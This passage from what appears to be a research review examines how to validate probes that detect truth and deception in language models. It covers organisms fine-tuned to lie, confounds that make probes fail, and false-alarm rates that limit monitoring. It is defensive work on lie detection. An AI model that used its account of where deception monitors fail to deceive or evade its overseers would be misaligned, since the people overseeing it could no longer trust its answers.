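| Spontaneous | 0.999 | 0.981 |

The directions fitted to instructed and spontaneous deception had a cosine similarity of 0.52 for fabrication and 0.44 for omission, far above the 0.01 expected by chance. So the probes trained on instructed deception transferred fairly well to spontaneous deception, but when they also had to identify the type of deception, they recognised only 16% of spontaneous fabrications and 39% of spontaneous omissions.

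Spontaneous deception is the better training data because an incentive was always present and no instruction revealed the label. A probe applied to the end of the prompt, before the model had replied, had an AUROC of only 0.60. Word overlap could still be a confound, since honest replies tend to repeat words from the stated fact and deceptive ones may avoid them.

Truth probes are also limited in detecting deception by omission. A misleading statement that is true is not a lie, so a perfect truth probe would not flag it. Berger (2026), in *Probing the Limits of the Lie Detector Approach to LLM Deception*, found that truth probes trained on plain statements flagged 79 to 84% of lies in three models, but only 47 to 57% of misleading statements that were not false.

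### Confound, changed representation or missing belief

A detector may fail on a model trained to lie because the detector's training data contained a confound, such as instruction, persona or compliance cues, which can correlate perfectly with truth. Fine-tuning may also have changed how the model represents lies. Or the model may never have believed its statement was false, in which case the statement was not a lie.

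The probe trained on opposed instructions failed even without fine-tuning, and the gender experiment suggests that its training data were confounded, or at least too narrow. The follow-up probe's decline is harder to explain. Cooney and colleagues refitted it to each organism using prompted lies, so it should have kept working if fine-tuning had only moved one direction shared by all lies. Trained lies may instead be represented differently from prompted ones, or the organisms may lack some of the beliefs they are assumed to hold. Hollinsworth and colleagues' results favour the first explanation for most of the organisms, since a more flexible probe with broader training data could still detect their lies.

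Other work also suggests that information about truth can survive training that changes a model's answers. *Honesty Is a Race* (2026) found that a probe fitted before reinforcement learning and left unchanged could still detect this information in models that had come to give the same verdict every time. The paper also cites an experiment on models that had learned to cheat at coding tasks. Probes refitted for that task still separated cheating from honest code, but refitted probes for general deception did much worse.

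A model can also lose the original belief. In *Knowingly Wrong*, Villegas-Suarez, Freire and colleagues (2026) taught Qwen3.6-27B false versions of 12 news events in two ways. One method used training answers from a model told to assert the falsehood, and the other used answers from a model given a coherent story in which the falsehood was true. Both methods made Qwen state the falsehood. After the story-based training, a truth probe usually scored the false version above the true one, which suggests that Qwen had adopted the false version and was not lying.

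Truth probes alone can't establish this, because a changed representation could produce the same scores. In other experiments by Villegas-Suarez and colleagues, fine-tuned models still gave true answers a higher probability than false ones in multiple-choice questions, while the probe became worse at telling them apart. The same ambiguity arose in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?* (2026) when its measure of falsity fell after training. Fitting the measure separately to each trained model gave the same results, so the fall was not caused by an outdated measure. When challenged, one trained model more often abandoned the facts that still scored as more false.

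To separate the three causes, researchers could train two organisms to give the same denial, one with the secret and one without it. The organism without the secret should read about it as a fact about some other model, so that the topic is equally familiar to both. The table shows what each cause, acting alone, would produce in the organism with the secret.

| Cause of failure | Prompted version of the lie, before fine-tuning | Original probe after fine-tuning | Probe refitted on trained lies about other secrets | Belief affects other tasks? |
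|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confound in the probe's training data | missed | missed | caught | yes |
| Changed representation | caught | missed | caught | yes |
| Missing belief | caught | missed | missed | no |

The refitted probe's training data would also need to include honest denials, and the other tasks would have to depend on the secret without mentioning it, as translation depends on the user's gender. If the belief affects those tasks but the refitted probe still misses the lie, the model may represent this secret differently from the other secrets, or in a form that a linear probe can't detect.

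## How to validate a probe so that association is ruled out

Most of the failures described so far were discovered when someone tested a probe on data its developers had not considered. Researchers can look for such failures in advance by following the eight steps below, though no single step rules out every alternative explanation.

### 1. Name the rival readings

A researcher should first list the properties other than truth that could explain a probe's high AUROC. For each property, they should find a test item that is either a false statement with that property or a true statement without it.

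| Rival reading | What the score would follow | Item that separates it from truth |
|---|---|---|
| Association | how often the terms occur together | a false statement that links closely related names |
| Likelihood | how probable the text is in its context | the true answer in a quiz that rewards wrong ones |
| Familiarity | how much training text covers the subject | an obscure truth beside a falsehood about a famous person |
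| Polarity | whether the statement contains "not" | "Paris is not in Japan" |
| Compliance | whether the answer obeys the prompt | a correct answer in a forbidden format |
| Persona belief | what the character in the prompt believes | a correct answer from a "flat-earther" |

For an honesty probe, the list should also include the instruction to be honest or deceptive, the writing style and the writer's identity. Writing the list before testing keeps a researcher from choosing tests after seeing which ones the probe passes, though the list alone doesn't rule anything out.

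### 2. Cross truth with each rival

Crossing two properties means including every combination of them in the data. The statements below cross truth with association, and their negated versions add polarity as a third property.

| Statement | True? | Association | True with "not" inserted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The capital of France is Paris | yes | strong | no |
| The capital of France is Lima | no | weak | yes |
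| The capital of Australia is Sydney | no | strong | yes |
| The capital of Australia is Canberra | yes | weaker | no |

Unlike negation alone, the statements about Australia expose a probe that reads association and reverses it for negated sentences, because that rule gives the wrong answer for Sydney.

The values in the third column need to be measured. Sydney probably occurs with "Australia" more often than Canberra does, but PMI corrects for the frequency of each word and might rank Canberra higher. Researchers should count how often the words occur, separately and together, ideally in the training text of a model whose data are public, and keep the pairs on which raw co-occurrence and PMI agree.

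Noise makes a confounded probe harder to spot than the earlier noise-free example suggests. Suppose a probe's score is t + 2a plus random noise with a variance of 1, where t is truth and a is association, each +1 or −1. Take the score of a random true statement and subtract that of a random false one. The difference has an average equal to the gap between the two groups' average scores, and a variance of 1 + 1 = 2. The AUROC is the chance that this difference is positive. For normally distributed noise, that is

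AUROC = Φ(gap/√2)

where Φ(x) is the probability that a standard normal variable falls below x.

| Statements compared | Average score, true | Average score, false | Gap | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Association agrees with truth | 3 | −3 | 6 | Φ(4.24) = 1.00 |
| All strongly associated | 3 | 1 | 2 | Φ(1.41) = 0.92 |
| All weakly associated | −1 | −3 | 2 | Φ(1.41) = 0.92 |
| Association is the reverse of truth | −1 | 1 | −2 | Φ(−1.41) = 0.08 |

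If the four kinds of statement are equally common, the overall AUROC is the average of these figures, 0.73. A probe that reads only truth, with a gap of 0.87, would have the same overall AUROC, but it would score 0.73 in every row. So you can't tell a weak truth probe from a strong association probe by the overall AUROC alone.

*Erasing the Wrong Thing* (He, Li and colleagues, 2026), a study of image representations, uses the general form of this calculation. An overall AUROC is an average of such comparisons, weighted by how common each group is. Suppose 90% of the true statements in a test set have strong associations and 90% of the false ones have weak associations. The comparison in the last row then has a weight of only 1%, and the overall AUROC is 0.98. Researchers should therefore report every row separately.

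Researchers should also use crossed data to choose the layer. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* used the earliest layer with the best score on held-out training data. This rule would have selected layers 4 and 5 for two of the probes, so the paper used role-play data to choose later layers for them instead. Very early layers are risky because association tends to dominate there.

The training data matter as much as the test data. Yu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer-Basin Representation Hypothesis*, trained probes on pairs of correct and wrong answers to multiple-choice questions. The answers were always labeled accurately, but the model preferred the correct answer in some training sets and the wrong answer in others. The baseline picked the answer with the highest average log probability per token. In all 12 combinations of model and dataset, probes beat this baseline when trained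 where the model preferred correct answers and fell below it when trained where the model preferred wrong ones.

Crossing truth with a named property exposes a probe that relies on that property instead of truth, but it can miss a probe that relies on a combination of properties. Truth and the six rivals in the list would form 128 combinations even if each had only two values, so most studies will cross truth with one or two rivals at a time.

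### 3. Compare with cheap baselines

A probe should do better than methods that need no activations from the middle of the model. *A Probe Direction Is a Property of Its Prompt* (Noël, 2026) examined probes for evaluation awareness, which are meant to detect whether a model recognises that it is being tested. A classifier that only counted words separated the test prompts from ordinary requests with an AUROC of 0.993, using words such as "choice" and "choices". A high score from activations on the same prompts is therefore weak evidence that the model recognises a test.

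Word counts are less useful for ruling out association, because association comes from the model's training text, not from the wording of the test statements. A baseline for association has to score the two names as a pair. Researchers can use pointwise mutual information (PMI) from a corpus or the dot product of the two names' word embeddings, which is easier to compute.

A probe on the model's embedding layer can't beat chance if it reads only the final full stop. Averaging the embeddings of all the words gives a fairer baseline, but a linear probe on this average still can't detect which names belong together.

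Log probability can also be too weak a baseline. On science questions from the ARC-Challenge set, choosing the answer with the highest average log probability gave Qwen2.5-7B an accuracy of 50%. Yu and colleagues then trained a linear probe only on pairs of wrong answers, to predict which one the model preferred when it saw all the options. The probe still picked the correct answer to 78% of new questions. A researcher who compared a correctness probe only with log probability would have credited the probe with information about truth, when the model's preferences already supply that information.

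Preference is hard to rule out as an alternative explanation, because a model answering sincerely should prefer what it represents as true. Comparing the two is most informative when the model has a reason to give a wrong answer, because the answer it prefers then differs from the one it represents as true.

These baselines detect giveaways in the wording and the kinds of association they measure, but they may miss indirect associations, such as a link between "Paris" and "France" through "Louvre". Beating a co-occurrence count is therefore weaker evidence that a probe tracks truth than succeeding when association is reversed.

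### 4. Use control tasks

A flexible probe can learn a task by memorising its training data. Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measure this danger by giving each word an arbitrary label, which it keeps in every sentence. A probe can learn these labels only by recognising individual words. They define selectivity as

selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

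"Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks" (Hewitt and Liang, 2019) tests probes that identify parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. It also trains each probe on a control task, in which every distinct word is assigned a random label, so the probe can succeed only by memorising. Selectivity is the accuracy on the real task minus the accuracy on the control task. A linear probe reached 97.2% on the real task and 71.2% on the control task, a selectivity of 26 points. A small neural network reached 97.3% and 92.8%, a selectivity of 4.5 points. The network's slight advantage on the real task may therefore come from its greater capacity to memorise.

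A researcher could train a truth probe with a random label for each city, then test it on new statements about the same cities. High accuracy would show that the probe can recognise cities, so the real test should use cities absent from training. This check would have made Levinstein and Herrmann's experiment with added negations easier to interpret, because memorisation may have affected the results.

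Selectivity depends on the representation as well as the probe. *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that a simple lookup table solves the control task for every word seen in training. *Probing via Prompting* (2022) found that control accuracy dropped substantially when the probes used a model with random weights, so control accuracy also depends on how easily the representation reveals a word's identity.

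A control task doesn't help rule out association, although *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability research, treats high selectivity as a sign that a representation encodes the target property. A probe that detects only association would also have high selectivity, because it would do well on affirmative statements and badly on random labels, which are unrelated to association.

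A difference-in-means probe has little capacity to memorise, but it still needs a control. Noël recomputed published directions after randomly swapping the two members of each training pair, which makes the resulting direction meaningless. These directions still reached 70 to 116% of the published scores, measured as the distance of the AUROC from 0.5. One reason is that the published method took the best result over all layers and ignored its sign, so a direction could score well by chance. For Qwen2.5-7B, the published score was 0.190, while the random swaps averaged 0.220 with one prompt format and 0.203 with another. Anyone who selects the best layer for a truth probe should also select the best layer for the shuffled version.

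### 5. Freeze one probe before comparing conditions

Refitting a probe for each prompt or training stage can create differences that come from the probe rather than the model, so researchers should also apply one fixed probe throughout.

Across Jayabahu's 14 variants of an instruction, refitted probes had AUROCs from 0.080 to 1.000 on conversations with rivals, while a single frozen probe had AUROCs from 0.875 to 1.000.

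A frozen probe can also give misleading results. When the prompt no longer stated the secret bit and the model had to work it out, a frozen probe fell to 0.282 in one Gemma model, while refitted probes reached 1.000. If only the frozen probe fails, the information is still available in some form, whereas if only the refitted probe fails, the likelier cause is its new training data. Reporting both scores helps locate the problem, but a probe that tracked association from the start will still track it after freezing.

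Freezing a probe is rarely possible when comparing different models, because a direction in one model's activation space has no fixed counterpart in another's. The choice of training prompts then becomes a serious source of variation. When Noël kept one evaluation prompt and changed only the ordinary prompt contrasted with it, the correlation between model size and probe score across four Qwen2.5 models moved from +0.94 to −0.82. Noël estimates that ranking the models reliably would take about nine pairs of prompts, on the favourable assumption that the models differ as much as published scores suggest.

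### 6. Erase the association direction and test again

If a probe reads truth, it should still work after association has gone from the activations. Linear erasure removes a property by making the average activation the same for every value of that property. A linear probe's average score for a group is simply its score for the group's average activation, so equal averages leave it no difference to use. *LEACE* (2023) proves that this condition is both necessary and sufficient: no linear classifier can beat a constant guess, under any of the usual training losses, exactly when the averages are equal. Its method achieves this with the smallest possible change to the activations:

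r(h) = h − W⁺PW(h − μ)

Here μ is the average activation, and W rescales the activations so that they vary equally in all directions. P keeps the part that correlates with the property, W⁺ undoes the rescaling, and the formula subtracts the result from h.

In the noisy example, removing *a* completely would leave a score of *t* plus noise, and the AUROC where association is reversed would rise from 0.08 to 0.92. If the probe had contained no truth component, that AUROC would move to 0.5.

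Fitting the eraser on affirmative statements where a always equals t erases truth along with association, so even a perfect truth probe would fail afterwards. More generally, He and colleagues prove that, for any correlation between association and truth, if standard erasure leaves a linear truth signal, then association must remain linearly readable among the true statements, the false ones, or both.

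Standard erasure can leave a signal behind when that signal is correlated with the label. In one set of chest X-rays, about 88% of the images that show a chest tube also show a collapsed lung, compared with 11% of those without a tube. After standard erasure, classifiers could still detect tubes among patients with the same diagnosis, even though a check on all the images together suggested that the erasure had worked. An alternative method removes the tube signal separately within each diagnosis. For a truth probe, this would mean erasing the difference between strong and weak association separately among true statements and among false ones. The data must still contain both true and false statements at each level of association.

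An erasure experiment also needs a control, because removing any direction may do some damage. *LEACE* measured LLaMA-7B's error in predicting text, in bits per byte. Erasing part-of-speech information raised the error from 0.69 to 1.73, while erasing random directions left it at 0.69. A cruder erasure method raised the error to 3.24, which would have exaggerated how much the model depends on part-of-speech information.

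Erasure guarantees that a linear probe cannot directly read whatever the association labels record, but only on the data used to fit the eraser, so a small signal may remain in new statements. Erasure also leaves nonlinear information, including the exclusive-or of association and "not" (whether exactly one of the two is present), which correlates with neither property alone in balanced data.

### 7. Intervene, with a likelihood direction as a control

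An intervention tests whether the model uses what the probe detects. A likelihood direction is a good control because it had much of the effect of a truth direction in Marks and Tegmark's experiments. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) uses their data to fit such a direction in Llama-3.1-8B by taking the difference in means at layer 12.

Shifts along the probe's direction and the control direction should have the same side effects on unrelated text. The evidence for truth is how much larger the intended effect is for the probe's direction. The statements again need to separate truth from rival properties such as association. Yu and colleagues steered Gemma-3-4B with a vector built from the average difference between correct and wrong answers. The vector favoured whichever answer the model already preferred, correct or not. If they had tested it only on questions the model usually gets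 right, it would have appeared to promote correctness.

If shifting activations along a probe's direction doesn't change the model's answers, the result is harder to interpret than if it does. In Jayabahu's game, one direction perfectly predicted the secret bit in a Gemma model that had learned to lie, but shifting the activations along it made at most 2 of 1,000 answers truthful. A monitor could still use such a direction, because monitoring only requires reading the truth, not controlling the answer.

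This step helps rule out the possibility that the probe decodes information the model doesn't use. If the model uses association to judge statements, this step can rule out association only through the comparison on crossed items.

### 8. Test on lies with verified beliefs

The final test of a lie-detection probe needs lies, along with evidence of what the model believes, because success on true and false statements doesn't establish that the probe detects lies. The model should consistently give the opposite answer when it has no reason to lie, and the belief should also affect how it does other tasks. Honest and dishonest answers should follow the same prompt. Some of the lies should be falsehoods closely associated with the subject of the question, such as naming Sydney as Australia's capital when the model knows it is Canberra.

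Labels can be poor even when annotators agree on them. DeceptionBench, a set of scenarios for measuring deception, has a reported 97.1% agreement with human judgements, but Gupta and colleagues found that 18% of its scenario prompts lacked the ground truth needed to judge an answer.

Research on human lies has the same weakness. *A persistent accuracy ceiling in automated verbal deception detection* (2026), a meta-analysis of systems that detect lies from people's words, found that in 26% of reports, researchers had inferred who was lying from plausible or unreliable criteria. Reported accuracy was about 5.7 percentage points higher when nobody could verify the truth. The meta-analysis also suggests that assigning people to lie or tell the truth may make the two groups easier to tell apart than they are in real life. Instructing a language model to lie could have a similar effect.

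Verifying what the model believes keeps sincere errors from being counted as lies, but the test still leaves out the lies that Cooney and colleagues warned about, which no other method can detect.

### How many alarms would be real

A detector with a good AUROC may still be impractical if lies are rare. Suppose it catches 80% of lies and wrongly flags 1% of honest answers, and one answer in 1,000 is a lie. Among 100,000 answers, it catches 80 of the 100 lies and wrongly flags 999 of the 99,900 honest answers. Only 80 of the 1,079 answers it flags, about 7%, are lies.

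These rates are realistic for existing probes. *Censored LLMs as a Natural Testbed for Secret Knowledge Elicitation* (2026) reproduced one of Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' deception probes and tested it on role-play scenarios. The probe had an AUROC of 0.963 and caught 86.7% of the deceptive answers at a false-alarm rate of 1%. If one answer in 1,000 were a lie, about 8% of the probe's alarms would be correct.

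AUROC barely reflects this problem. In the noisy example, a gap of 2 gives an AUROC of 0.92, but a cut-off that flags only 1% of honest answers would catch 37% of lies.

For half the alarms to be real at 80% recall, the false-alarm rate would have to fall to about 0.08%. To be 95% confident that the rate was below that, a researcher would need to test the detector on at least 3,750 honest answers and see no false alarms. The reproduced probe's cut-off came from only 1,000 ordinary answers.

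The honest answers should also come from the setting where the detector will run. Sturgeon and colleagues found that moving a truth probe from plain text to a chat format shifted its scores, although the direction still separated true from false. Such a shift would hardly change the AUROC, but the old cut-off could flag far too many answers or almost none.

### What happened to probes for malicious prompts

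Researchers have already run several of these tests on probes that detect harmful requests. In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) trained classifiers on the last-layer activations of Gemma, Llama and Qwen models. Accuracy exceeded 98% on held-out prompts from the same datasets, but was at most 30.5% on harmful prompts from HarmBench, which was not used in training.

A baseline that counted words and short phrases reached 84 to 100% accuracy on the original datasets, so wording alone was enough to predict most of the labels. Wang and colleagues then had GPT-4o make harmful requests harmless while keeping their structure, for example by changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes still flagged 63 to 92% of these requests. When GPT-4o reworded the harmless requests, the probes classified 83 to 100% of them as harmless. The probes also flagged 40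 to 80% of safe questions that contained alarming words, such as "How to kill a Python process".

The harmful and harmless training prompts came from different collections, so phrasing correlated with the label, much as association correlates with truth in affirmative statements. The bomb and bread prompts have the same phrasing, like a pair in a contrast set, and they show that these probes relied on surface patterns. The models may still represent harm, and probes trained on such pairs might find a better direction for it.

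### What the procedure can miss

A probe can pass every planned test and still depend on a property that nobody thought to list, as the follow-up probe in Gemma 4 apparently did. The best protection is testing the probe in settings that weren't used to design it, although this can reveal a problem without identifying the cause.

Crossed data are also unnatural. Few people write "Lyon is not in Peru", and a model may process odd sentences differently from ordinary ones. A probe that detects truth in normal text could fail on crossed data, or it could succeed by detecting signs of how the researcher built them. Ordinary text also contains some statements in which association and truth disagree. In the test set where they agree 90% of the time, 1,000 true and 1,000 false statements would include 100 truths with weak associations and 100 falsehoods with strong ones. Pairing each of these truths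 with each of these falsehoods gives 10,000 comparisons in which the false statement has the stronger association, enough for a rough check on the constructed data.

The labels usually record facts, but a truth probe should track what the model represents as true. A model is most likely to represent a wrong answer as true when association favors that answer, and these cases are also the hardest in the crossed test. Suppose a model misjudges 30% of the true statements with weak associations and 30% of the false ones with strong associations. A perfect probe for what the model represents as true would have an AUROC of only 0.70 on these statements, and a researcher might wrongly conclude that the probe tracks association.

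Discarding the questions that the model gets wrong avoids this problem, but the test then can't distinguish a probe that tracks facts from one that tracks the model's beliefs. Researchers should therefore keep a separate set of falsehoods that the model repeats even when the questions are reworded and its answers are challenged. A truth probe should score these falsehoods as true.
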